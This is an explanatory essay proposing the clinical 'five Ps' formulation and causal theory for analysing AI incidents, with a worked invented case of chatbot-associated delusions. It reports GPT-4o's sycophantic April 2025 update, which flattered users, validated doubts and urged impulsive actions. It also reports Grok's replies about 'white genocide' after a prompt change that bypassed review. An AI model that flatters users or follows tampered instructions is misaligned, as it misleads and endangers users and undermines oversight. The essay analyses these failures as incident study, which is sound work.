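# Using clinical formulation to analyse the causes of AI incidents

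## What clinical formulation is and what it would explain in an AI incident

A clinical formulation is a written, revisable explanation of how one particular problem arose and why it continues. Psychologists and psychiatrists use it to decide what to do about the problem. One common version, the five Ps, covers the presenting problem and the predisposing, precipitating, perpetuating and protective factors.

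Harms that involve AI systems need explaining too. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot every night for a month, comes to believe he has a secret mission, and ends up in a psychiatric ward. His family, his doctors and the company behind the chatbot will all want to know why. What should the explanation contain?

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, tracks AI incidents through press coverage. One entry, *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis and Mental Health Crisis* (2026), concerns several users who suffered delusions, depression, hospital stays or family breakdown. According to the entry's summary, which an AI system wrote and which does not represent the OECD's official views, the chatbot's interactions "directly triggered" these harms. They may have, but ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), and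 most of them came to no such harm. A clinical formulation would also address why these users fell ill, why they fell ill when they did, and why the trouble continued once it had started, none of which a trigger alone can explain.

### The five Ps

*Case Formulation in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Psychosis* (Spencer, 2024) uses the psychologist Tracy Eells's definition of a formulation as a hypothesis about what caused a person's problems, what precipitated them and what maintains them. It also serves as a plan for treatment. Because the formulation is a hypothesis, the clinician has to rewrite it if, for example, it says that sleeplessness maintains a patient's paranoia but the paranoia doesn't change when the patient sleeps better.

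Macneil, Hasty and colleagues (2012), in *Is diagnosis enough to guide interventions in mental health?*, give clear examples for each heading, and the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners puts a plain question to each of the four kinds of factor in its *Four Ps template*. Put together, they come to this:

- The presenting problem is the harm or difficulty to be explained, stated specifically. For a person with a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder it might be that she cannot keep a job and that her self-harm has damaged her health.
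- A predisposing factor is a condition present beforehand that made the problem more likely, such as a brain injury, a childhood trauma or a family history of mental illness. (Why this person?)
- A precipitating factor is an event or change that set the problem off, such as a debt, a court case or a bout of drug use. (Why now?)
- A perpetuating factor keeps the problem going or makes it worse. Insomnia does this in mania, and avoidance does it in anxiety. (What sustains it?)
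- A protective factor lowers the risk or limits the damage. Friends, skills and interests all count. (What is working?)

Spencer illustrates the scheme with a person who has recently begun to hear voices. The person's mother was a single parent with serious mental health difficulties, and the child went first to a neighbour, then into care, then through a series of foster homes. The person came to believe "I am unlovable" and coped by following the rule that they were OK if they were in a relationship. This history, the belief and the rule are the predisposing factors. The rule held for years, until the relationship ended and the person could not find another partner. That loss and the failure to find someone new are the precipitating factor.

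The perpetuating factors came next. The person likes somebody's profile on a dating app, hears nothing for several days, concludes that no one will ever love them, and feels sad and angry. They keep checking the app, and they ring and harass their former partner. The presenting problems now include the voices, loneliness, poor sleep, lateness at work and the former partner's threat of a restraining order. The protective factors are a supportive friend (whose calls the person has stopped answering), a dog to walk, other dog walkers to chat to, and kind colleagues.

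Clinicians separate what started a problem from what keeps it going, largely because a therapist can do something about the checking and the phone calls but nobody can undo the foster homes or the break-up. When Spencer polled international experts on what a formulation of voices or persecutory delusions must include, they favoured simple formulations that concentrate on the perpetuating factors.

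### Where the scheme came from

Two professions give different accounts of how clinical formulation began. Psychiatrists trace it to Adolf Meyer, a Swiss psychiatrist who built up the psychiatry programme at Johns Hopkins University from 1910. He held that a patient with fatigue, low mood and vague aches needed an analysis of his whole life more than a diagnosis. Meyer used a life chart, which set illnesses and life events side by side so that the doctor could look for connections. According to *What is formulation in psychiatry?* (Owen, 2023), the chart could grow unwieldy and Meyer gave little guidance on which of its many facts mattered, a weakness he admitted himself.

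Psychologists usually trace formulation to the Maudsley Hospital in London in the early 1950s. Hans Eysenck, Monte Shapiro and Victor Meyer worked out treatments there one patient at a time, partly because few tested treatments existed. Meyer became known for formulating cases in front of audiences of professionals. He told the patient his provisional explanation and changed it as the treatment went on. In 1979, he and his student Ira Turkat published the first definition of formulation in the behavioural literature. They said a formulation should relate all the patient's complaints to one another, explain why they developed, and predict how the patient will behave.

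George Engel published *The need for a new medical model* in *Science* in 1977, between those dates. He argued that the dominant biomedical model of disease left no room for the social, psychological and behavioural aspects of illness, and proposed replacing it with a "biopsychosocial" model. The new model was enormously influential but not very specific. *Looking forward to a decade of the biopsychosocial model* repeats a common remark among clinicians that they use and teach the model without knowing what it is.

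The Ps gave clinical formulation some structure. Owen calls their origins "somewhat obscure" and traces them mainly to Maudsley psychiatrists who brought epidemiological thinking to Adolf Meyer's teaching. By the time Weerasekera published *Formulation* (1993), trainee psychiatrists already knew a grid with four Ps (predisposing, precipitating, perpetuating and protective) along one side and biological, psychological and social factors along the other. The five-P version adds the presenting problem as a separate heading. *Strategies to Formulate, Present, and Document Complex Cases and Avoid Critical Omissions* (Chang, Ho, Rustad and colleagues, 2026) recommends eight Ps, and the additions include patterns, prognosis and plans.

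It is less clear how widely clinicians use any of this. Owen thinks the four Ps have fallen out of use in psychiatry, while Spencer reports that NHS mental health services in Britain increasingly use the five Ps. Both may be right, since Owen is writing about psychiatrists and Spencer about services where psychologists and nurses also write formulations.

### Formulation and diagnosis

A diagnosis assigns a person to a category. PsychDB's *Biopsychosocial Model and Case Formulation*, a teaching page for psychiatry trainees, uses depression to show how a formulation differs from a diagnosis. A patient who meets five of nine listed criteria has a major depressive episode, and the formulation explains how this patient came to be depressed. Macneil and colleagues cite the point that two people with the same diagnosis may have few or no symptoms in common.

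Many clinicians want both diagnosis and formulation. Diagnoses help to organise services, settle insurance claims and assemble comparable groups of patients for research, which a formulation of a single case cannot do. Guidance from London's Institute of Psychiatry, which *Diagnostic formulation* reproduces, requires a provisional diagnosis in every initial formulation, however uncertain the case. Mohtashemi, Stevens and colleagues (2016) interviewed twelve psychiatrists for *Psychiatrists' understanding and use of psychological formulation*. The psychiatrists described formulation as an addition to diagnosis, used when a case was risky or complicated. One thought it unnecessary for a patient with bipolar disorder, whose illness she regarded as biological. Others lacked the time for it in fifteen-minute appointments.

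Some psychologists would keep formulation and drop diagnosis. Lucy Johnstone, whose work Spencer discusses at length, argues that the two are incompatible because a formulation presents a patient's distress as an understandable reaction to her life, while a diagnosis presents it as the symptom of an illness. Johnstone worries that once a patient has been diagnosed, the history of abuse or deprivation behind her distress will be overlooked.

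The best argument for keeping both diagnosis and formulation may be a patient whom Chang and colleagues describe. Ms A was 71, recently widowed, low in mood, neglecting herself and struggling to concentrate. Her case looked like another depression if one emphasised her widowhood and earlier depressions, and like Alzheimer's disease if one emphasised her poor concentration. A brain scan found a tumour. A clinician could have written a fluent formulation of Ms A's grief, with something under every heading, and still missed the tumour. An analyst of an AI incident could similarly write a moving story about a lonely user and miss a software fault because nobody looked for one.

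Databases label AI incidents using taxonomies, which are fixed sets of categories. An incident taxonomy works roughly like a set of medical diagnoses. It makes cases possible to count but doesn't have to explain how any one case came about.

### No theory of causes inside

The five Ps contain no theory of what causes what, and Spencer calls the scheme "atheoretical". In her voice-hearing example, the belief "I am unlovable" comes from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which therapists look for beliefs of that kind. A psychodynamic therapist, looking for unconscious conflicts, could write something quite different about the same childhood under the same heading. An entry under "predisposing" also explains little by itself. Poverty and maltreatment in childhood raise the risk of many mental health difficulties, but they do not explain why this person hears voices.

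Owen wants a stricter rule that admits a factor only where there is evidence that factors of that kind can cause problems of that kind. He considers anything else a guess. Even such evidence is hard to apply, because it comes from groups and the formulation concerns one person. In an example Owen takes from law, researchers may have shown that social stress contributes to depression across a population, but a judge has to decide whether it contributed to this claimant's depression. Owen suggests checking whether the factor was present in this case, whether its effect in the group studies is large, and whether the person's complaint got better or worse as the factor changed.

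These checks carry over to AI incidents quite well, but the group evidence does not, at least not yet. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on delusions during chatbot use as a mixture of press accounts, case reports, conceptual papers and early clinical data. Under Owen's rule, an analyst would have to present much of what they would like to write about a chatbot's part in a harm as conjecture.

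### AI incidents and a few technical terms

The OECD defines an AI incident, in short, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including injury to a person's health. The OECD monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) classes a news story about delusions and hospital admissions as an incident because the story reports harm that people had already suffered, not only a risk of harm. Because the definition includes indirect harm, an event can qualify even if the AI system played a small part, so classing it as an AI incident does not settle what caused it.

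Most of the incidents discussed below involve chatbots, and a few terms recur.

A language model is the program that produces a chatbot's replies. It has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text, and it replies by predicting a likely continuation of what the user has typed. Its replies can therefore sound warm or authoritative without being based on verified facts, as Olisaeloka and colleagues point out. Companies train the model further on user feedback, in which people rate or compare its answers, to make the kinds of answers people prefer more likely.

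A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user's messages. Users usually can't see it. Chat memory is a feature that carries details from earlier conversations into later ones.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this is inaccurate or against the user's interests. Training on feedback can produce it, since people tend to like being agreed with. In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) reports that the updated model praised ordinary remarks and gave up correct answers under slight pressure. Commentators called this a sycophancy problem, an alignment failure, reward hacking or over-optimisation, and Jeong complains that none of these labels connected to anything systematic.

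The press often uses "AI psychosis" for delusions that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis, and "chatbot-associated delusions" is the more careful term.

### A proposal, so far

These terms can be used to sketch a rough formulation for the man in the psychiatric ward. The presenting problem is his admission, on a particular date, with a fixed belief in his mission. Predisposing factors may include a family history of psychosis and a trained tendency in the chatbot to agree with its users. The precipitating factor may be that he lost his job, or that the company switched on chat memory, in the week the belief began. Sleepless nights and replies that elaborate on the mission would perpetuate the belief. A sister who calls a doctor is a protective factor. So is a warning after hours of continuous use, even if it failed to appear when it should have.

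The clinical scheme needs one substantial change to fit AI incidents. Its biological, psychological and social columns all describe a single patient, but the factors in an AI incident lie at four levels: the user, the AI system, the company that provides it, and the surrounding setting. Some of the vulnerability may therefore lie outside the user.

Applying the five Ps to AI incidents is a proposal, not an established practice. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published analysis that takes an AI incident through all five headings, though several works come close. One is Jeong's M-CARE, a case-report format that Jeong has applied to twenty cases. Its thirteen sections include a presenting concern, a history, alternative diagnoses and a treatment plan. However, the patient in M-CARE is the model, so the format describes the model's misbehaviour and has no section for the person hurt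 by it.

*Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?* (Fukui, 2026) discusses another use of clinical methods on an AI, a psychiatrist's assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview over about twenty hours. The assessment was done for the model's welfare and did not investigate an incident. Fukui, who is also a psychiatrist, observes that the assessor used only the psychodynamic tradition and that other traditions would have drawn attention to other things. Anyone who fills in the five Ps must also choose which tradition to use, because the headings do not specify one.

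*PsyProbe* (2026) describes a counselling chatbot that already uses the five Ps. It fills in the five headings, plus one for impact on daily life, from what the user says. It leaves a heading empty when the user's words do not support an entry, and incident analysts should do the same. However, the system models the user's problems and does not investigate harm that a chatbot may have caused. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts causes into system-related, contextual and cognitive factors, a scheme that draws on systems safety and not on clinical practice.

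Clinicians who write about chatbot-associated delusions already use some of the vocabulary of formulation. Dohnány and colleagues write that user and chatbot factors together "precipitate and maintain" symptoms. Olisaeloka and colleagues attribute the delusions to person, platform and context together, not to a single cause. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* tabulates published accounts by the user's vulnerability, the suspected mechanism and the amount of exposure, which is close to a table of predisposing and perpetuating factors.

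## When one cause is enough and when it is not

Filling in five headings takes time, and some incidents do not need it. If a shop's chatbot gives every customer the wrong opening hours because an employee mistyped them, the typing error is nearly all that anyone wants to know. An analyst therefore has to decide first whether a single cause is enough. That depends on what counts as a cause and on what happens when several causes together produce one harm. Philosophers, epidemiologists and lawyers have long studied both questions.

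### The counterfactual test

Analysts usually check a suspected cause with the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test. They ask whether the harm would still have happened, or been as bad, without the factor. If so, the factor was probably not a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is a simple and often reliable way to rule causes out.

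The counterfactual test is less reliable for ruling causes in than for ruling them out, because too many things pass it. In *Causation Outside the Law*, Lipton (1992) describes a driver who speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction while driving at a normal speed. Had he never sped, he would have reached the junction at a different moment and missed the lorry. Yet nobody would call the speeding a cause of the crash, and Lipton explains that this is because it did not make a crash any more likely. Analysts of AI incidents also need to check whether a factor made the outcome more likely. A delayed train may have given a man the idle hour in which he first opened a chatbot, but delayed trains don't make delusions more likely, so the delay does not belong in the formulation.

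The test can also miss real causes. If two hunters shoot a man dead at the same moment, he would still have died if only one of them had fired, so neither seems to have killed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses advice, which is closer to what chatbots do. People usually decide for several reasons, and often nobody can show that a person would have decided differently without one piece of advice. A chatbot that urged a man to quit his job may have contributed to his quitting even if he had four other reasons.

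### A short circuit and a house fire

Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) begins with a house fire that experts conclude was caused by a short circuit. They can't mean that the short circuit was necessary, since an overturned oil stove would also have started a fire. They can't mean that it was sufficient either, because there would have been no fire if nothing flammable had been nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right place.

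When experts say a short circuit caused a fire, Mackie argues, they mean it was one part of a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire. The set also included the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler, and without the short circuit the rest of the set would not have started the fire. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, an Insufficient but Necessary part of a set that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient.

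In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if P happens exactly when "(A and X) or Y" is true, and neither A nor X is enough alone. In the house fire, A is the short circuit, and X is the inflammable material and the missing sprinkler. Y covers all the other sets of conditions that would be enough to start a fire, such as a lit stove falling against a curtain.

Someone who says "A caused P" is usually making four claims that need checking. A is at least an INUS condition of P, A was present, the other conditions in its set were present, and no complete set without A was present. Suppose someone says the man in the psychiatric ward fell ill because his chatbot kept agreeing with him. The chat logs must show that it did agree. The other conditions in the set, perhaps sleeplessness and a family history of psychosis, must also have been present. There must also have been no other complete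 set, such as one involving a drug that would have made him psychotic that week with or without a chatbot.

Nobody can list everything that belongs in X and Y for a human being. Mackie regards this as normal, since one can have good evidence that a short circuit combined with other conditions to start a fire without being able to name them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of this family of theories also object that reliable generalisations about sufficient conditions hold almost only for inorganic physical processes, and that diseases and human decisions don't follow such settled patterns. This objection is harder to answer, and it seems right about prediction. An analyst can still use Mackie's structure to see what a causal claim commits her to, provided she doesn't claim to have found every condition.

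Mackie's account also applies to a common excuse, that the harm would have happened anyway. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they hadn't, the head of their organisation would have sent two others. By the counterfactual test, they don't seem to have caused it. Mackie says they did, because the set of conditions that included the other two men was never complete. A company could similarly argue that a user would have found another chatbot just as agreeable as its own. That may well be true, and it would be a reason to change more than one product, but it doesn't show that this product played no part.

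Mackie's idea of the causal field matters even more for AI incidents. A causal question always involves a comparison, and the answer changes with the comparison. For example, a man who was exposed to radiation has skin cancer. The radiation may be the cause if the question is why he has cancer now when he didn't before, but it can't be if the question is why he has cancer when other men with the same exposure do not.

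Much of the argument about whether "the chatbot" or "the illness" caused someone's delusions may come from people making different comparisons. A sister compares her brother with how he was before he used the chatbot, while the company compares him with millions of other people who used the same model and stayed well. They can both be right, because their comparisons roughly match two different questions that clinicians ask, "Why now?" and "Why this person?" This is a reason to answer those questions under separate headings.

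### Causes with several components

Epidemiologists have a similar model that deals more directly with rates of disease. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a particular case of disease, which they call a component cause, as something that came before the disease and without which, if other conditions were fixed, it would have occurred later or not at all. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of components that inevitably produces the disease, and one disease can have several sufficient causes. Epidemiologists often draw each sufficient cause as a pie with its components as slices.

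Rothman and Greenland give the example of a broken hip. A person injures her head and never quite recovers her balance. Years later she falls on an icy path and breaks her hip. Her shoes, the wind and the lack of a handrail may all have played a part. These components act at very different times but still belong to one sufficient cause. A clinician would recognise the head injury as a predisposing factor, the ice as a precipitating factor and the lack of a handrail as a missing protective factor. Rothman and Greenland don't use those labels, and their model explains how a problem starts but has no separate place for what keeps it going.

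People notice some components more than others. Most of us say the switch turns on the light, but the light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb. We remember these other components when one of them fails, such as when the bulb burns out. Rothman and Greenland think we single out the switch because it is usually the last component to act and the only one anybody has to touch.

Removing any one component prevents every case that depended on it, so a company can prevent harm without knowing all the causes. For example, a change of diet can prevent the intellectual disability that phenylketonuria can cause, even though many people regard this inherited disorder as purely genetic. Likewise, a change to the chatbot might have kept some users from developing delusions, even if everyone who developed them turned out to have an inherited vulnerability.

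### An invented example

Suppose some users of a chatbot are vulnerable, some versions of the model are sycophantic, and researchers know how often users develop delusions over a year. Suppose also that these two factors cause all the differences between groups. The figures below are invented.

| Cases per 100,000 users | Ordinary model | Sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|
| User not vulnerable | 1 | 2 |
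| User vulnerable | 2 | 10 |

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 vulnerable users of the sycophantic model, ten develop delusions. If they had used the ordinary model instead, there would have been two cases, so eight of the ten, or 80%, are attributable to the sycophantic model. There would also have been two cases if the users of the sycophantic model had not been vulnerable, so 80% are attributable to the vulnerability as well. The two shares add up to 160%.

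The two shares add up to more than 100% because some people needed both factors to fall ill. If we assume, for simplicity, that neither factor ever protects anyone and that nobody had two complete causes at once, then one of the ten would have fallen ill anyway, one needed only the vulnerability, one needed only the sycophantic model, and seven needed both. Those seven count towards both the model's share and the vulnerability's share. Their illness can't be divided numerically between the two factors, so a verdict of "half the user, half the model" would be made up.

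Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer. The rate is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) gives a similar example with smoking and asbestos, in which removing smoking would prevent 30 of 35 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25 of the same 35. The shares attributable to each cause can add up to more than 100%, and their total has no upper limit, because a case can have any number of component causes.

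The shares of cases attributable to different causes can add up to more than 100%, because one case can have several causes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics replied by adding up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, which left much less than 40%. Their subtraction assumed that each cancer had only one cause. Somebody who argues that most of these users had a psychiatric history, so little is left to attribute to the chatbot, is making the same mistake.

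The invented figures also show that the sycophantic model's effect depends on how many users are vulnerable. If ten million people all used the sycophantic model and 1% of them were vulnerable, there would be 208 cases in a year. Switching everyone to the ordinary model would prevent 107 of them. Removing the vulnerability would prevent only 8, because nearly all the cases are among the many people at low risk. If half the users were vulnerable, there would be 600 cases. Switching models would then prevent 450, and removing the vulnerability would prevent 400. The sycophantic model therefore roughly doubles the number of cases in the first population and quadruples it in the second. Rothman and Greenland describe this when they write that the strength of a cause depends on how common its complementary causes are.

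Which cause people notice also depends on what varies among the cases they see. Rothman and Greenland borrow an example about chickens with yellow shanks, a trait that requires both certain genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see the trait in only one of them and call it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain but feeds some birds white corn, will call it dietary. Similarly, a company that gives one model to many kinds of people may mainly notice the users' vulnerabilities, while a clinic with many vulnerable patients who use different chatbots may mainly notice differences between the chatbots.

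Different figures would have justified naming a single cause. If the rates had been 1 for both kinds of user with the ordinary model and 10 for both kinds with the sycophantic model, changing the model would prevent nine cases in ten, while removing the vulnerability would prevent none. Most users would still stay well, so other conditions would also have to be in place, but investigating the users' vulnerability would have little point.

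### Why people still pick one cause

People readily name one cause, even if causes come in sets. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to explain this habit in *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised in 1985). Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds two main principles in their answer. People pick out what is abnormal, and they pick out what somebody freely and deliberately did.

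Nobody blames a house fire on oxygen, because its presence is normal, but somebody might blame oxygen for a fire in a laboratory that normally excludes it. What counts as normal also depends on who is asking. In Hart and Honoré's example of a famine in India, a peasant blames the drought, while an international food authority blames the government, which did not build up reserves although other governments do.

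When one of the possible causes is a deliberate act, people may name it as the only cause. Suppose person A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, and person B deliberately pours petrol on the flames just as they are dying. People say that B burned down the forest.

Critics complained that Hart and Honoré had relied only on their own sense of how people talk. Summers accepts this criticism but argues that psychologists have since tested both principles with invented scenarios and found them well supported, though in need of refinement. Lipton is less satisfied, because we say that an old man died of pneumonia even though that isn't abnormal, and the drought would help to explain the famine even if there were a drought every year. Abnormality is a good guide to what people will notice, but an analyst shouldn't leave a factor out just because it is ordinary. For example, if every chatbot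 on the market is somewhat sycophantic, sycophancy is normal but may still be doing harm.

People also pick causes they can control. Accident investigators build this into their definitions. Ladkin, writing about how accident reports use the word "cause", quotes a US Air Force instruction that counts an act, omission or condition as a cause if correcting or avoiding it would prevent the mishap. The instruction also covers anything that "starts or sustains a mishap sequence", which is close to what clinicians call precipitating and perpetuating factors.

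People also pick a cause because they want somebody to answer for the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates explaining an event from attributing responsibility for it, and notes that the two can differ. For example, an employer may have to pay for harm that an employee caused. In most legal settings, an agent can be responsible for the whole of a harm while being only one of its causes. So a court deciding who is liable for a death after chatbot use doesn't have to find that the chatbot was the only cause, and an analyst can list several causes without clearing anyone of responsibility.

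Naming one cause is quick, which matters while the harm is still going on, and it links the problem to a person or department. It often also shows what to repair, since the factor that changed last is frequently the easiest to change back. These advantages hold even when there are other causes, as long as the named cause is real. A hurried analyst can get that wrong as easily when naming one cause as when filling in five headings.

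A single cause seems to be enough when it harms nearly everyone exposed to it and nobody would think of changing the other conditions the harm depends on. It is not enough when only a few users out of many are harmed, or when the same kind of harm could easily happen again through a different cause. Two incidents from the spring of 2025, which the companies explained publicly, show how hard it can be to tell whether one cause is enough.

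### Grok and the changed prompt, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering everyday questions on the social network X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions such as how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, what a baseball player had earned and what had happened in a wrestling match. CNBC tested Grok and got similar replies. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed the claim that white South African farmers face genocide.

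xAI posted an explanation late the next day, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints in full. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt on X. It directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI already had a review process for changes to the prompt, and whoever made this change had circumvented it.

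The company reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It did not say who had made the change, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out, or exactly what the new instruction was.

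The changed prompt explains the strange replies very well. It passes the counterfactual test, since a question about HBO would hardly have led to South Africa without it. The timing of the change also fits. Nothing about the users seems to have mattered, because baseball fans and wrestling fans got the same treatment. Grok's general tendency to follow its system prompt was also necessary, but it was a background condition, like oxygen in a fire. An engineer who had to stop the replies that morning needed to know only about the prompt.

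The failure of review also passes the counterfactual test, if one assumes that a reviewer would have rejected the change. xAI had a review process, but an employee could get round it.

Hart and Honoré's second principle may explain why the weak review gets less attention. If somebody deliberately broke the rules, his act looks like the cause, as the petrol on the bracken did, and the weak review looks like background. Lipton discusses a closer case of theirs, in which a defendant carelessly leaves a lift shaft open and a boy, pretending to be the lift operator, invites a man to step into it. Under Hart and Honoré's theory, only the boy is the cause of the man's injury. Lipton objects that the open shaft was surely a cause too, even if we blame only the boy.

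Even on Hart and Honoré's theory, carelessness is still a cause of harm that someone else does deliberately, if people commonly exploit that kind of carelessness. If a car is stolen after its owner leaves it unlocked overnight in New York, the owner has helped to cause the theft. xAI had some warning that someone might tamper with Grok's prompt. In February, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Grok had briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. Three months later, someone apparently made another unapproved change.

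In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Nazis, and xAI froze its account on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that an update to an "upstream code path" on 7 July had altered the chatbot's behaviour. The broadcaster KEYT reported that the update was active for 16 hours. xAI blamed several instructions in it, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Simon Willison noted on his weblog that this text did not appear anywhere in the history of the prompts xAI had been publishing, so the promise xAI made in May had evidently not covered all of Grok's instructions.

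Better review in May might not have prevented the July failure. xAI attributed that failure to a faulty update, not to an employee evading the rules, and a review may have taken place and missed the problem. There were also earlier causes. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data, so he wasn't surprised that Grok could produce toxic content when its instructions encouraged it. In Mackie's terms, xAI had removed one sufficient set of conditions in May and left others in place. The OECD incident monitor's entry *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that X was investigating offensive posts by Grok again in March 2026, but its short summary gives no cause.

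Whether one cause is enough depends on the presenting problem. The changed prompt is enough to explain the replies about South Africa on 14 May. But if the problem is that unwanted instructions reached the public three times in five months, the changed prompt explains only one of the three, and an analyst has to look at how xAI approves, tests and publishes Grok's instructions.

### GPT-4o and the sycophantic update, April 2025

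OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update, a few weeks earlier, is a more complicated case, though it looks simpler. The company published two explanations within days of each other. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, names essentially one cause, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its list of remedies went beyond that cause and included more testing by users before release. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

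In outline, OpenAI updates a model by developing many small adjustments, testing them separately and then combining them into a new version. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to give answers that score highly on several reward signals. These measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

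The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the shift larger. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

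This is close to a textbook set of component causes, except that nobody outside OpenAI can say which components were needed. Three changes allow eight versions of the model, including the one with no changes, and testing each change on its own covers only three of them. A company can run the counterfactual test in a way that no clinician can, by retraining the model without each change in turn and measuring how much it flatters people. OpenAI reported no such experiment and called its explanation an early assessment, so an analyst should treat the explanation as preliminary.

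OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and those tests are the other half of the explanation. Its standard evaluations, including some of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to these impressions, and later said this was the wrong call.

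The A/B test was probably a weaker safeguard than it looked. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal was based on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will do well in a test that counts them.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to what its expert testers noticed.

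OpenAI could roll back the April update without knowing which change in it had caused the flattery. "The April update caused it" is therefore enough of an explanation if the aim is to remove the behaviour quickly. It doesn't help much with building the next update, because the company presumably still wanted better memory and fresher data and had to learn how to include them without the flattery. Blaming only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would have been worse in one way, because that explanation sounds precise, and OpenAI might have removed that signal and kept releasing models without checking them for sycophancy.

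*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites both incidents as examples of "system factors", its term for problems in an AI system's training and design, and notes that the cause of the GPT-4o failure was not obvious even to OpenAI. It describes system factors as predisposing a system to fail, and contextual factors, such as a malicious web page, as precipitating the failure. The Grok case doesn't fit that division very well. A system prompt is part of the system, but somebody changed this one at 3:15 in the morning and the trouble followed within hours. Under the five Ps, that change is a precipitating factor regardless of where in the system it was made.

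Both explanations also come from companies describing their own failures. xAI attributes its failure to an unnamed person's action and leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check this. OpenAI's explanation is more credible because it is far more detailed and the company admits to a bad decision, but its claims about reward signals rest on evidence that only OpenAI has.

Both explanations are also about what a chatbot did. OpenAI wrote that the April model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, but its account does not cover what any particular user did next.

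## Gathering the evidence and sorting the factors

To explain what happened to one user, an analyst needs evidence about both the person's life and the chatbot, and a way to relate the two. The procedure below takes its steps from clinical formulation, accident investigation and incident reporting.

1. State the harm and its dates.
2. Build a timeline.
3. List everything that might have contributed, without judging it yet.
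4. Assign each factor to a P and a level.
5. Write down the evidence for each factor and how much confidence it deserves.
6. Draw the links between the factors.
7. Choose one preventive measure for each important factor.

The man in the psychiatric ward can serve as the example. Call him Martin. Everything about him is invented.

### The harm and the timeline

The presenting problem is better stated as Martin's fixed belief in a secret mission, which led him to lose sleep and a friendship, than as his admission to hospital. His sister rang a doctor the day before he was admitted, and without her call he would have stayed at home. Treating the admission as the problem would therefore make her call the precipitating factor, even though it helped him. The statement should also leave out any explanation, because calling the problem "Martin's chatbot-induced psychosis" would assume a cause before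 anyone has investigated it.

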